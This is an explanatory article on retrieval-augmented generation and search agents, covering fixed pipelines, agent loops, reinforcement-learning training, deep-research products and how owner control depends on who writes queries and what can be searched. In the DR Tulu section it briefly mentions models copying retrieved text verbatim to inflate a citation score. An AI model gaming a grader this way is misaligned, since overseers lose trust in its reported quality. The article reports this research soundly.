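# Model-directed search and the decline of fixed retrieval pipelines

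## How a fixed retrieval pipeline works and what its owner controls

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages of outside text before it answers a question. Without them, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can produce from its trained weights alone. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its prompt, makes parametric knowledge measurable by defining it as the model's response to a question on its own, correct or not.

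The knowledge in a model's parameters stops when training ends and is hard to revise afterwards. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* partly for that reason, because people can read and edit a collection of documents kept outside the model. Microsoft's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) and indexes* recommends the method for answers that depend on private documents or on information that changes often.

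The early systems were fixed pipelines. Their designers set the retrieval steps in advance, and the steps ran the same way for every question. They searched a corpus (the set of documents available to the system) chosen by the system's owner, who also ran the search. The owner could therefore set a knowledge boundary, which is a limit on the outside material the system may use. The owner can list, inspect and change everything within that boundary.

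Since 2024, many systems have abandoned this design. Models increasingly write their own queries and decide how often to search, and many search the open web instead of a chosen corpus. A system can adopt either change without the other, and the two changes affect the owner's control differently. The fixed pipeline is the baseline for judging both changes.

### From documents to an answer

In a fixed pipeline, before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages and builds an index from them, which is the data structure the search tool uses. Lewis and colleagues split each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, 21 million in total. Their index used about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression.

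When a question arrives, the pipeline turns it into a query, compares the query with the index and fetches the k passages that match best. It then joins the passages to the question, and the language model writes an answer from the combined text. The designers choose k. Lewis and colleagues trained their models with 5 or 10 passages and used up to 50 in testing.

Microsoft, in a tutorial for its commercial search service, calls this pattern classic RAG and notes that it uses a language model only in the last step. The model that writes the answer therefore doesn't choose what it reads. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer designs, describes the older control flow as retrieving once and then generating.

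### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search looks for the query's own words. It uses an inverted index, which lists, for every word, the passages that contain it and how often it occurs in each. The standard scoring rule, BM25, adds up a score for each word of the query. A passage scores higher if it contains the word often, somewhat lower if it is long, and much higher if the word is rare in the corpus. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives a version in which the rarity weight is log(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. With a million passages, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7.

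Embedding search matches passages to a question by meaning. A trained neural network converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The pipeline converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A search about time off for new fathers can then return a passage headed "paternity leave", and Microsoft notes in its documentation that matches can also cross languages. Because a trained network determines what counts as close, the retriever can have its own biases, including a bias toward particular answers.

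Neither keyword search nor embedding search is better on every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, a keyword method, accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a test in which the system checks claims that mostly concern named people and things, BM25 scored slightly higher (75.1% against 74.5%). *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports a larger advantage for BM25 on business questions, which contain precise terms. The corpus had many passages that resemble the right one but state something false. With ten passages from each method, BM25 scored 82 to 83% and embedding search 67 to 70%.

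With BM25, an owner can see which words produced a match, which a pair of similar vectors doesn't show. A BM25 index is also faster to rebuild. For 21 million passages, *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) reports about 30 minutes to build an inverted index, compared with 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the embeddings and another 8.5 hours to index them.

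### The answer as a sum over passages

Lewis and colleagues wrote the pipeline down as a probability. Let x be the question, y an answer and z a passage. In the simpler of their two models, RAG-Sequence, the probability of the answer given the question is

$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The first factor, p_η(z | x), is the weight that the retriever gives to passage z for this question. It grows with the similarity of the two vectors, and η stands for the retriever's trained parameters. The product after it is the probability that the language model writes exactly this answer when given the question and that one passage. The answer has N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The i-th token is y_i, and y_{1:i−1} stands for all the tokens before it. The symbol θ stands for the weights of the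 language model, here BART, which has about 400 million. The sum covers only the k passages that the search returned, so the formula is an approximation that leaves out the rest of the 21 million.

A search might return two passages, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. If the model would give a certain answer with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, the answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The second model, RAG-Token, recalculates the sum at every token, so one answer can combine several passages. Commercial pipelines of the kind Microsoft documents put the question and all the search results into a single prompt, without a weighted sum.

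The formula shows what the system's owner can and cannot control. Outside text enters only through z, which must be a passage in the index. But θ appears in every factor of the product, so the model's parametric knowledge influences every token of the answer, whatever the search returns.

Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the network that encodes questions, but they kept the passage vectors fixed because updating them would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly. This mattered for control because the index remained separate, so they could replace it without changing the model.

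### One model, two Wikipedias

They tested such an exchange. In addition to the December 2018 index, they built one from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and they listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. They then asked the same model questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, without retraining it in between.

| Index in use | Correct for leaders of 2016 | Correct for leaders of 2018 |
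|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's answers followed the documents in the index. Changing the index would have made little difference if the model had been answering from its weights. In the two mismatched cases, the model correctly named the other year's leader only about ten times and three times out of 82.

The test was favourable, with a single question template and a kind of fact that Wikipedia states plainly, yet about three in ten answers were wrong even with the right index. The test also does not explain the 12%. The model may have remembered some former leaders, or the 2018 articles may still have mentioned them. Still, it is good evidence that an owner can change a system's answers by changing its index.

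### Four powers of an owner

This design lets an owner do four things. The first is to list what is searchable. The corpus is a finite set of documents, so if a user asks whether the system could have retrieved a certain report, the owner can check and answer yes or no. Lewis and colleagues stressed that their index held raw text and was therefore "human-readable".

They also called it "human-writable", and the owner's second power is to replace or delete its contents. A hospital that withdraws a treatment guideline can remove it from the index, and no later search will return it. Deletion does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps anything it learned about the guideline in training.

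Third, an owner can rerun a query on the same material. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports a test of this with FAISS, the search library that Lewis and colleagues used. Repeated searches gave identical results in every configuration, on both CPUs and GPUs, as long as the experimenters controlled settings such as random seeds. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cautions that randomness can enter at other stages. An owner who repeats a question months later on an unchanged index can expect the same passages, though perhaps not the same wording in the answer.

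The fourth power is to see which passages the model was given, which helps the owner trace a wrong answer to its source. If the right passage never reached the model, the search failed. If it did, the problem is in the model or in how the pipeline packed the text. Lewis and colleagues ran a similar check on FEVER, where human annotators had marked the Wikipedia articles containing the evidence for each claim. The top passage came from one of those articles in 71% of cases, and at least one of the articles was among the top ten in 90%.

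However, knowing which passages a model was given doesn't show how much it used them. Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five passages and tracked how much weight each passage carried at each token. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* carried a high weight as the model began the title, but the weights evened out after the title's first token. BART could complete the title from "The Sun" without any passages. Apparently, the passage prompted the model to begin the title, and the model completed it from what it had learned in training.

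Safety researchers value keeping knowledge outside the model because people can control and monitor what enters a system even when they cannot interpret its internals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs, and that a system's reliance on an external resource can make its use of that resource identifiable. The essay *Large Knowledge Models*, updated in July 2025, applies this idea to RAG and recommends it as a way to depend less on language models' faulty and opaque memories.

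### Limits that were there from the start

Drexler's condition covers training as well as use, and a language model trained on a large part of the public web does not meet it for most topics of general interest. Lewis and colleagues compared their system with closed-book models, which answer without searching. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, answered 34.5% of Natural Questions correctly from memory, against 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. Their own system also drew on memory, and was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage over older systems that could only copy answers out of passages, and it does improve accuracy. But an owner who wants every answer to come from the corpus will get some correct answers that have no source there.

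A model can also ignore its passages altogether. In early trials on tasks such as story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that the retriever began fetching the same documents for every input. The language model then learned to ignore them and performed like BART without retrieval.

How often a model gives its trained answer when a document contradicts it depends heavily on the document and the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reviews two older results that seem to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues had swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text no longer fit the new name, while Xie and colleagues used passages that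 were fluent throughout.

Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 factual questions, each paired with one sentence that confidently stated a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence 97.6 to 99.1% of the time. When the model gave its own answer before seeing the sentence, the rate fell to about 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect, and the five models in the study then followed the sentence in only 6 to 71% of cases.

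These results are mostly reassuring for an owner because a correction in the corpus will usually override the model's outdated memory, though an error in the corpus will usually override accurate memory too.

Smaller open models behave less predictably. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 of them prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though model families differed a good deal. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it. An owner who wants to know how closely a model follows its retrieved passages has to measure it with the pipeline's own prompts and documents,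 because a rate from someone else's test may not apply.

The corpus can also be out of date, which explains the 4% accuracy on questions about the present in the index test. It can be too small or of the wrong kind. Wikipedia has no answer to some of the questions that Lewis and colleagues used, including one about the weather in Volcano, California. A careful model would decline to answer when the passages don't contain enough information, but *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites 2025 work by Joren and colleagues in which strong models often made up an answer instead.

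A fixed pipeline sometimes misses an answer that is in the corpus. Mishra and colleagues point out that the result depends entirely on the first query, which comes from a user's question that may be vague or may need facts from several documents. The pipeline has no step for detecting missing information and searching again. Microsoft now advises customers to start new projects with what it calls agentic retrieval, in which a language model helps plan the search, though its tutorial still describes the classic pattern as simpler and a good choice where it meets the need.

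## How a model runs its own search, step by step

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. Unlike a fixed pipeline, it can respond to a poor result by searching again. The model, rather than its designers, works out the steps for each question. The designers build the harness, which is the software and instructions that give the model tools and set its limits.

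### The steps of the loop

The agent first judges whether it needs to search. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes several signals for this. Some systems search when the model gives a low probability to the words it is writing. Others search when repeated answers to the same question disagree, or when the network's internal activations indicate doubt. More recent agents reason about the question in writing and request a search when they need information they lack.

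The agent then breaks the question into sub-questions and writes one or more queries. The harness runs them and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model can currently read. Results usually arrive as excerpts, and a separate tool opens a whole page. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents one tool that returned five excerpts of up to 512 tokens each and another that returned the full text of a document. After reading, the agent either revises its plan and searches again or writes an answer.

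### The loop as a sequence of decisions

Liu and Zhu describe the loop with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. At step t the agent has a history

$$h_t = (x, s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_i = (\tau_i, a_i, o_i)$$

Here x is the question and s_i is the record of step i. Each record holds the reasoning that the model wrote (τ), the action it took (a) and the observation (o), meaning whatever the tool returned. The model then produces its next piece of reasoning and its next action:

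$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The symbol π_θ is the policy, and θ again stands for the language model's weights. An action can be a search with a particular query, a request to open a document, or a final answer. After a search or a page visit, the harness adds the observation to the history and the next step begins. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a budget limit, if one is set. Liu and Zhu allowed 128 turns and 150 minutes per question. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of these steps.

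Mishra and colleagues treat the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process with a finite horizon. It is partially observable because the agent has access only to the parts of the corpus its queries have returned. The finite horizon is the limit on steps.

In the formula for the fixed pipeline, the retriever chose passages from the question alone, and the weights θ affected only how the model wrote the answer. In the loop, θ also affects which documents the model reads, because each query depends on its earlier reasoning and everything it has read so far. The owner still decides which tools exist, what material they can reach and how large the budget is.

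### A worked example

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full trajectory of a small agent trained from a model with 7 billion parameters. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born.

| What prompted the search | Query | What the result supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The question gives the perfume's name but not the singer's | "Curious fragrance information" | Curious is a Britney Spears perfume |
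| The agent now has the singer's name | "Britney Spears birthplace" | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi |
| The agent's reasoning treats the city and state as still unsettled | "McComb, Mississippi location" | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |

The agent correctly answered "McComb, Mississippi". The first search is a hop, a search step whose result the agent needs to write the next query. The second query contains a name that is not in the question, so no fixed rule for rewording the question could have produced it. A version of the model that the researchers trained without search incorrectly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

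The third search was unnecessary, because the agent was looking for a city and state that the previous passage had already given. Its reasoning before the search reads more like confusion than an attempt to verify its conclusion, which is how Jin and colleagues interpret the search.

### Why repeated search helps

A second try at each search can greatly improve the chance of finding every document a question needs. Suppose that one search finds a needed document 70% of the time and that searches succeed or fail independently. The chance of finding all four documents for a four-hop question is then 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%. With two tries per hop, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3² = 91% for each document and 0.91⁴ ≈ 69% for all four. A third try per hop would raise the chance of finding all four to 90%.

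Real searches are not independent. The same query returns the same passages on an unchanged index, so a second try helps only if the agent recognises that the first failed and words the new query differently enough to reach other documents. If every second try repeated the first, the figure would stay at 24%.

Jin and colleagues compared their agent with ordinary RAG, using the same family of models, the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia. On average across seven question sets, RAG gave the exact reference answer 30.4% of the time and the agent 43.1%. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult multi-hop questions, RAG scored 5.8% and the agent 19.6%.

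Some of that gain came from training, which the RAG model had not received. Two methods that only prompted a model of the same size to search repeatedly averaged 23.9% and 20.6%, both worse than searching once. At least for a small model, repeated searching was of little use until the model had been trained to do it.

The agents that search most don't get the most answers right, either. Liu and Zhu ran their six agents on 830 hard questions over a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% with a median of 33. Accuracy was closely correlated with the share of relevant documents that an agent's queries found (0.99, though across only six agents).

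### Planning in parallel, in sequence or as a tree

Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways of planning queries. In parallel planning, the model writes all its sub-questions in one pass and the system can run them at the same time. This is fast and suits a question such as where two national parks are, because neither lookup depends on the other. It fails on the perfume question, because the second query depends on the first result. The model also can't revise a parallel plan when a result is poor.

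In sequential planning, the model writes each query after reading the previous results, as the agent in the example did. This handles questions in which one part depends on the answer to another, but it takes longer and costs more, and an early mistake can carry through every later step.

A tree-based planner tries several ways of breaking up the question and drops those that look weak. In RAG-Star, a system in the survey, the model adds a new sub-question and answer to a promising branch. A second model scores the addition against retrieved text, and the score influences which branch the system extends next. Such a planner can combine dependent and independent searches, but Shi and colleagues consider it hard to train.

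A model can also write its whole plan before searching, even when later questions depend on earlier answers. In *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a model writes two to four sub-questions with numbered gaps, such as "What city is #1 from?", and fills each gap once it has the earlier answer. The system's owner could therefore inspect the plan before the first search, which isn't possible with a purely sequential agent.

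Agents that plan in sequence can still send several queries in one turn. In Liu and Zhu's tests, GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 queries per search turn, while gpt-oss-120b sent one at a time. On average, gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many turns.

### Learning to search from people and prompts

Researchers first taught models to browse by having them imitate people. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser for OpenAI's GPT-3. Its commands let the model search Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, scroll, quote a passage and end the session. People recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of how they answered questions with this browser, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to issue the same commands.

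They also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

Browsing ended when the model issued the end command or reached its limit on either actions (100 in the tests) or quoted text. The model then wrote its answer with only the question and the quotes as input. A reader could therefore see all the outside text available to the model as it wrote, though the model also drew on what it had learned in training.

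In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to run a search loop by prompting alone. Their prompt included a few worked examples, each of which cycled through written thoughts, actions and observations. The model could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer.

ReAct scored higher than a prompt that had the model reason without searching on the fact-checking test FEVER (60.9% against 56.3%), but slightly lower on the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the HotpotQA trajectories by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated earlier thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned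 nothing useful.

*ReAct* credited the method's success to combining reasoning with action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed this. In experiments on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, it traced the method's performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. The experiments did not cover web or document search, but the weak scores of prompted loops in Jin and colleagues' comparison also suggest that a good prompt is not enough.

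### Learning to search from final answers

Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Nobody shows the model when to search or what to ask. A program compares its final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,\xi)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\pi_\theta(\xi \mid x; R)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\xi \mid x; R)\right]$$

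where ξ is the whole trajectory, R is the search engine and r is the reward. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and β sets its strength. The reward doesn't count searches, yet the model searched more as training went on, presumably because searching led to more correct answers.

A trajectory contains text from both the model and the search engine. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved tokens, so only the tokens that the model wrote count toward the training loss, the quantity that determines how the weights change. The model still reads the retrieved passages as context. Without the mask, training would adjust the model as if it had written those passages itself. Average accuracy was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

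Exact matching is a crude reward. For a question about the title of Weezer's debut album, the reference answer was "The Blue Album". The agent found a passage describing the album as self-titled and often known as "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". Jin and colleagues list this as a failure, although "Weezer" is the album's actual title.

*ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month, also trained models to search by reinforcement learning without giving them any reasoning steps to copy.

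### Training methods in 2026

A single reward at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. If a good plan fails because of a bad query, training discourages both. Chen and colleagues therefore train planning and searching separately. They train the planner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the sub-questions in a human-written plan. If the model's plan has n sub-questions, the human plan has m, and k of them match in meaning, the reward is 2k/(n + m). The part that runs the searches learns by imitating 14,604 filtered examples. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the combination averaged 37.6% on four multi-hop tests, compared with 32.4% for a version of Search-R1.

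Long reports need another kind of reward because they have no single correct answer to match. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16,000 trajectories generated by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a second model uses to grade each report. The training system searches the web for material to write the first rubrics and adds new ones as training proceeds, based on what the model produces. Some of the new rubrics penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score.

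This second stage raised the average score on four report-writing tests from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive system. The model also learned to choose among its tools. It used a search tool for academic papers 90% of the time on one scientific test, while web search and browsing made up about 55% of its tool use on a more general test.

Other work extends the training to longer runs. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents that handle both images and text, using trajectories with more than 75 tool turns and a context of 128,000 tokens. Untrained agents make poor use of such long runs, so the method begins with guidance from another model and lengthens the runs gradually. *TrajLong* (2026) moves trajectories into a training stage before the usual fine-tuning. It describes a variant that keeps tool results as context but masks them from the loss, much as Search-R1 does.

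The search tool can also learn from the agent. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) alternate between training an agent and training its embedding retriever. To choose the retriever's training examples, they rank passages first by whether each one led the agent to a correct final answer, then by relevance to the query. The top passage is used as a positive example only if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60 out of 100 for relevance. This retriever's rankings are even harder for an owner to explain than those of ordinary embedding search, because they also reflect what helped a particular agent.

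### Deep-research products

A deep-research system is a search agent that works through many sources for minutes or longer and writes a cited report. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025) dates the first such product to December 2024, when Google released Deep Research in its Gemini assistant. OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025, and Anthropic released a research feature for Claude in April.

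OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a product that takes 5 to 30 minutes per request. OpenAI trained the underlying model, a version of o3, by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and the model learned to plan a search and to backtrack. In a sample run about a 2012 journal article, the agent had trouble with a page on the journal's site, considered looking for a cached copy, and then tried another search. The printed trace marks each search and page visit but omits most of the queries.

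OpenAI also published a graph in which the pass rate on expert-level tasks rises with the number of tool calls the agent is allowed to make. This is compatible with Liu and Zhu's finding that the best agents search less, because OpenAI varied the budget of one system, while Liu and Zhu compared different models. Extra searches bring diminishing returns. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86 to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that stopping early would not have changed its answers.

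Later versions of deep research give users more control over a run. In July 2025 OpenAI made deep research available with a visual browser through ChatGPT's agent mode. Since February 2026 users have been able to connect it to other apps and data sources, restrict its web searches to trusted sites, follow its progress, and interrupt a run to add instructions or sources.

### Where the loop fails

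An agent can answer incorrectly because it never found the necessary document, or because it found the document and still made a mistake. Liu and Zhu could separate the two cases because people had marked which documents in their corpus were sufficient to answer each question. For five of the six agents, between 52 and 64% of errors occurred in runs that had found none of these documents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, slightly more than half of the errors came after the agent had found at least one. Better queries would help when the agent misses the documents, and more careful reading or checking would help when it finds them.

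Many runs go wrong near the start. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) examined failed runs on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, and attributed about 78% of the failures to the stage before the agent had settled on a reliable search direction.

Repeated queries are another common problem. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find out who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played the sheriff in *Bonanza*. The agent identified the actor as Ray Teal and searched for a film with both men. When the result didn't name one, it sent the same query again and received the same passage. Its next query included the director Sam Peckinpah, whose name wasn't in any of the printed results and probably came from the model's memory. The search returned Peckinpah's biography, and the agent gave his name instead of the correct answer,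 Louis King.

*QREF* (2026) measured such problems in WebSailor, a stronger agent that sends queries in batches. Of 1,992 batches, 47% had at least one fault, such as vague or nearly identical queries. These two faults often occurred together, which makes sense because a vague query gives the agent little to vary. Liu and Zhu found that redundant queries were rare in their six agents but a sign of failure when they occurred.

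Some agents stop too early. *SciExplore* (2026) describes one that was looking for mutations in a particular gene associated with a brain condition. It ran one reasonable search, found no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no evidence existed, without trying a synonym or a broader search. In *LifeSearch* (2026), the agents had no user to reply to them, yet GPT-5.6 Sol and another recent model sometimes ended a task by asking a clarifying question instead of doing the research.

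Agents trained with reinforcement learning still have this problem. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) found that trained agents made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors were search loops, premature partial answers or mistakes in combining the evidence. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes defining in advance what evidence each research step needs, so that an agent continues until it has that evidence.

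Agents can also search for too long. In Liu and Zhu's tests, successful runs usually found their evidence early and stopped soon after. Unsuccessful runs found only some of it or none, then searched much longer without finding the rest.

Long runs can also fill the context, because every result takes up space in it. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the six agents, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because its context was full. In many of those runs it had already retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question. WebGPT avoided this by starting each step with a fresh context and a short written summary, which was its only memory of earlier steps. The system in *Don't Stop Early* gives each research step only the outputs of the steps it depends on. These methods save space, but the agent loses any detail that the summary or an earlier output left out.

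## Who writes the queries and what can be searched

A model can direct its own searches without access to the open web. WebGPT and the agent that connected a perfume to Britney Spears both wrote their own queries, but WebGPT sent them to Bing, while the agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. These systems differ in corpus openness, which is how far the searchable material extends beyond a collection that the owner has listed and can change. Corpus openness is separate from query autonomy, which is how far the model, rather than a fixed procedure, decides the queries and the number of searches.

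The usual terms don't separate who writes the queries from what can be searched. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) defines agentic retrieval only by the model's autonomy in deciding what to search for, how many queries to send and whether the results are good enough. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) also has agents decide what to retrieve, but its definition of "agentic RAG" adds large, frequently changing content and lists web search among the tools. Someone who hears that a company has adopted agentic RAG therefore can't tell whether the system searches anything outside the company's own documents.

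A collection can be very large without being open. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on fixed collections that include 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles and a web corpus of 400 billion tokens. Nobody could read all of either one, but a program can list every document in it and delete any of them.

A study that changes autonomy and openness together can't show which one caused a difference. An Icelandic trial changed both when it compared a curated collection with the open web.

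### Four combinations and what the owner keeps

Microsoft's products and research cover all four combinations of who writes the queries (the user or a model) and what is searched (a company's documents or the web). Its classic RAG pattern sends the user's question to an index of the customer's documents. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives a model tools to search a company's existing document index. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offers web search in three modes. In the simplest, the model forwards the user's question directly to the search tool. In the other two, which Microsoft calls agentic search and deep research, a reasoning model manages the search itself.

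| | Collection the owner has listed | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure supplies the query | Classic RAG | Azure web search without reasoning |
| Model writes the queries | AgenticRAG over company documents | Azure deep research |

With classic RAG, the owner can list what is searchable, replace or delete it, rerun a query on the same material, and see the passages the model received.

Azure web search without reasoning leaves the query nearly as fixed, since the model only decides whether to search. But the index belongs to Bing, so the system's owner can't list its contents or correct a page, and can only block whole websites or limit the search to chosen ones. The same query may later return different results because the web and the search engine keep changing. The owner keeps part of the fourth power. The response records the query and the cited pages and, on request, the address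 of every source consulted. Another option returns the search excerpts, but it works only with reasoning models, so the owner of this simple system can see which pages supplied text but not the text itself.

With AgenticRAG, the documents stay in the company's own index with their access controls. The company can still list them, and once it removes one from the index, no later search will find it. Rerunning a question becomes less reliable because the agent may write different queries the next time, though a given query still returns the same results from an unchanged index. The company can still see what the model read, but there is more of it. The harness also deletes older search results from the model's context when space runs short, so a complete record has to be kept outside that context.

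Deep research removes the ability to list and delete, and it makes reruns less reliable because both the queries and the pages can change. It still provides a fuller record than the simple web mode. Azure reports each query, each page the model opened and each search within a page, and it can return the excerpts.

Opening the corpus removes the owner's control over what can be searched, but letting a model write its own queries leaves that control in place and mainly affects whether a run can be repeated. These conclusions follow from how the systems work rather than from the experiments on autonomy, which measure how much answers or search results improve when a model writes its own queries over a fixed collection.

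### One archive, two ways to search it

*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed pipeline with an agent on the same 46,709 government records from Ming and Qing Taiwan. Both systems wrote their answers with Claude Sonnet 5 and used the same search backend. The backend merges keyword and embedding results, then reorders them with a reranker, a model that scores each passage against the query.

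The pipeline turned each question into several queries, pooled the results and gave the model the best 15 passages at once. The agent wrote its own queries, received the best five passages per search and could search again as often as it chose. It searched more than once on 68 of the 120 questions.

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, using reference answers that another model had written from the correct documents. The agent averaged 4.21 and the pipeline 4.12, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.65). The agent scored significantly higher on relevance, but with four qualities tested, one such result is weak evidence. On a second test of 102 questions that needed no grader's judgment, the agent scored 96% and the pipeline 92%, again not a significant difference. With no search at all, the same model averaged 2.31 on the archive questions, so either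 way of searching added at least 1.8 points, about 20 times the 0.09-point difference between them.

The averages are close, but the differences on individual questions are large. The agent scored higher on 41 questions, the pipeline scored higher on 44, and they tied on 35. Some of that is surely noise in the grading, but part of the difference is real, because the average rose to 4.36 when GPT-5.5 read both answers with their cited passages and picked the better one.

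One question was about an edict relayed "on the ninth day of the fifth month". The record containing the answer had been split into two passages. The pipeline kept only one passage per document and kept the wrong one, so it concluded that no such record existed. The agent's third search returned the same wrong passage. The agent then put the date back into its query, and its fourth search returned the right one.

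Another question asked how much customs revenue had actually reached Fujian. The correct answer was 340,000 taels, after two deductions. In its second query, the agent switched from the final total to the total allocated, and the search returned a separate, later transfer. The agent added three transfers and answered 1,100,000. The pipeline's pooled search retrieved the right record, and the model answered correctly.

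In both cases, the outcome depended on the agent being able to change its query. But the pipeline failed because of a rule about duplicates, which its designers could fix without an agent. The pipeline was also strong because it rewrote each question into several queries before searching.

### Company documents

AgenticRAG shows a much larger effect. Its search tool accepts up to five queries per call and returns up to ten results for each. A second tool finds words inside a document, a third opens the document in windows of 1,800 lines, and a fourth summarises progress when the context fills up. After 15 steps, the harness forces the model to answer.

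Suresh and colleagues tested the agent on 861 questions from BRIGHT, a benchmark built from StackExchange posts. They measured recall@1, the share of a question's relevant documents that appear in first place. A single search through the company search system scored 8.4%. The agent, which searched through the same system, scored 43.5% with GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of that gain comes from a weak starting point. The company search system favors speed and scale over ranking quality, and the best embedding retriever in the comparison reached 27.8%. The agent also read whole documents and ranked them by grading its own citations, so the gain comes from query writing, reading and judging together. Limiting the agent to one query per call barely changed recall (44.8%, against 43.5% with five) but raised its tool calls from 4.8 to 6.8.

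FinanceBench has 150 questions, each about a single company filing, and the filings average 143 pages. Traditional RAG answered 24% correctly and the agent 92%, close to the 94% that GPT-5-mini reached when given the right pages. The agent probably did so much better than traditional RAG because it could move around inside a document. On customer-support questions from the website builder Wix, the best fixed retrieval was already good, and the agent raised the factuality score only from 0.85 to 0.96.

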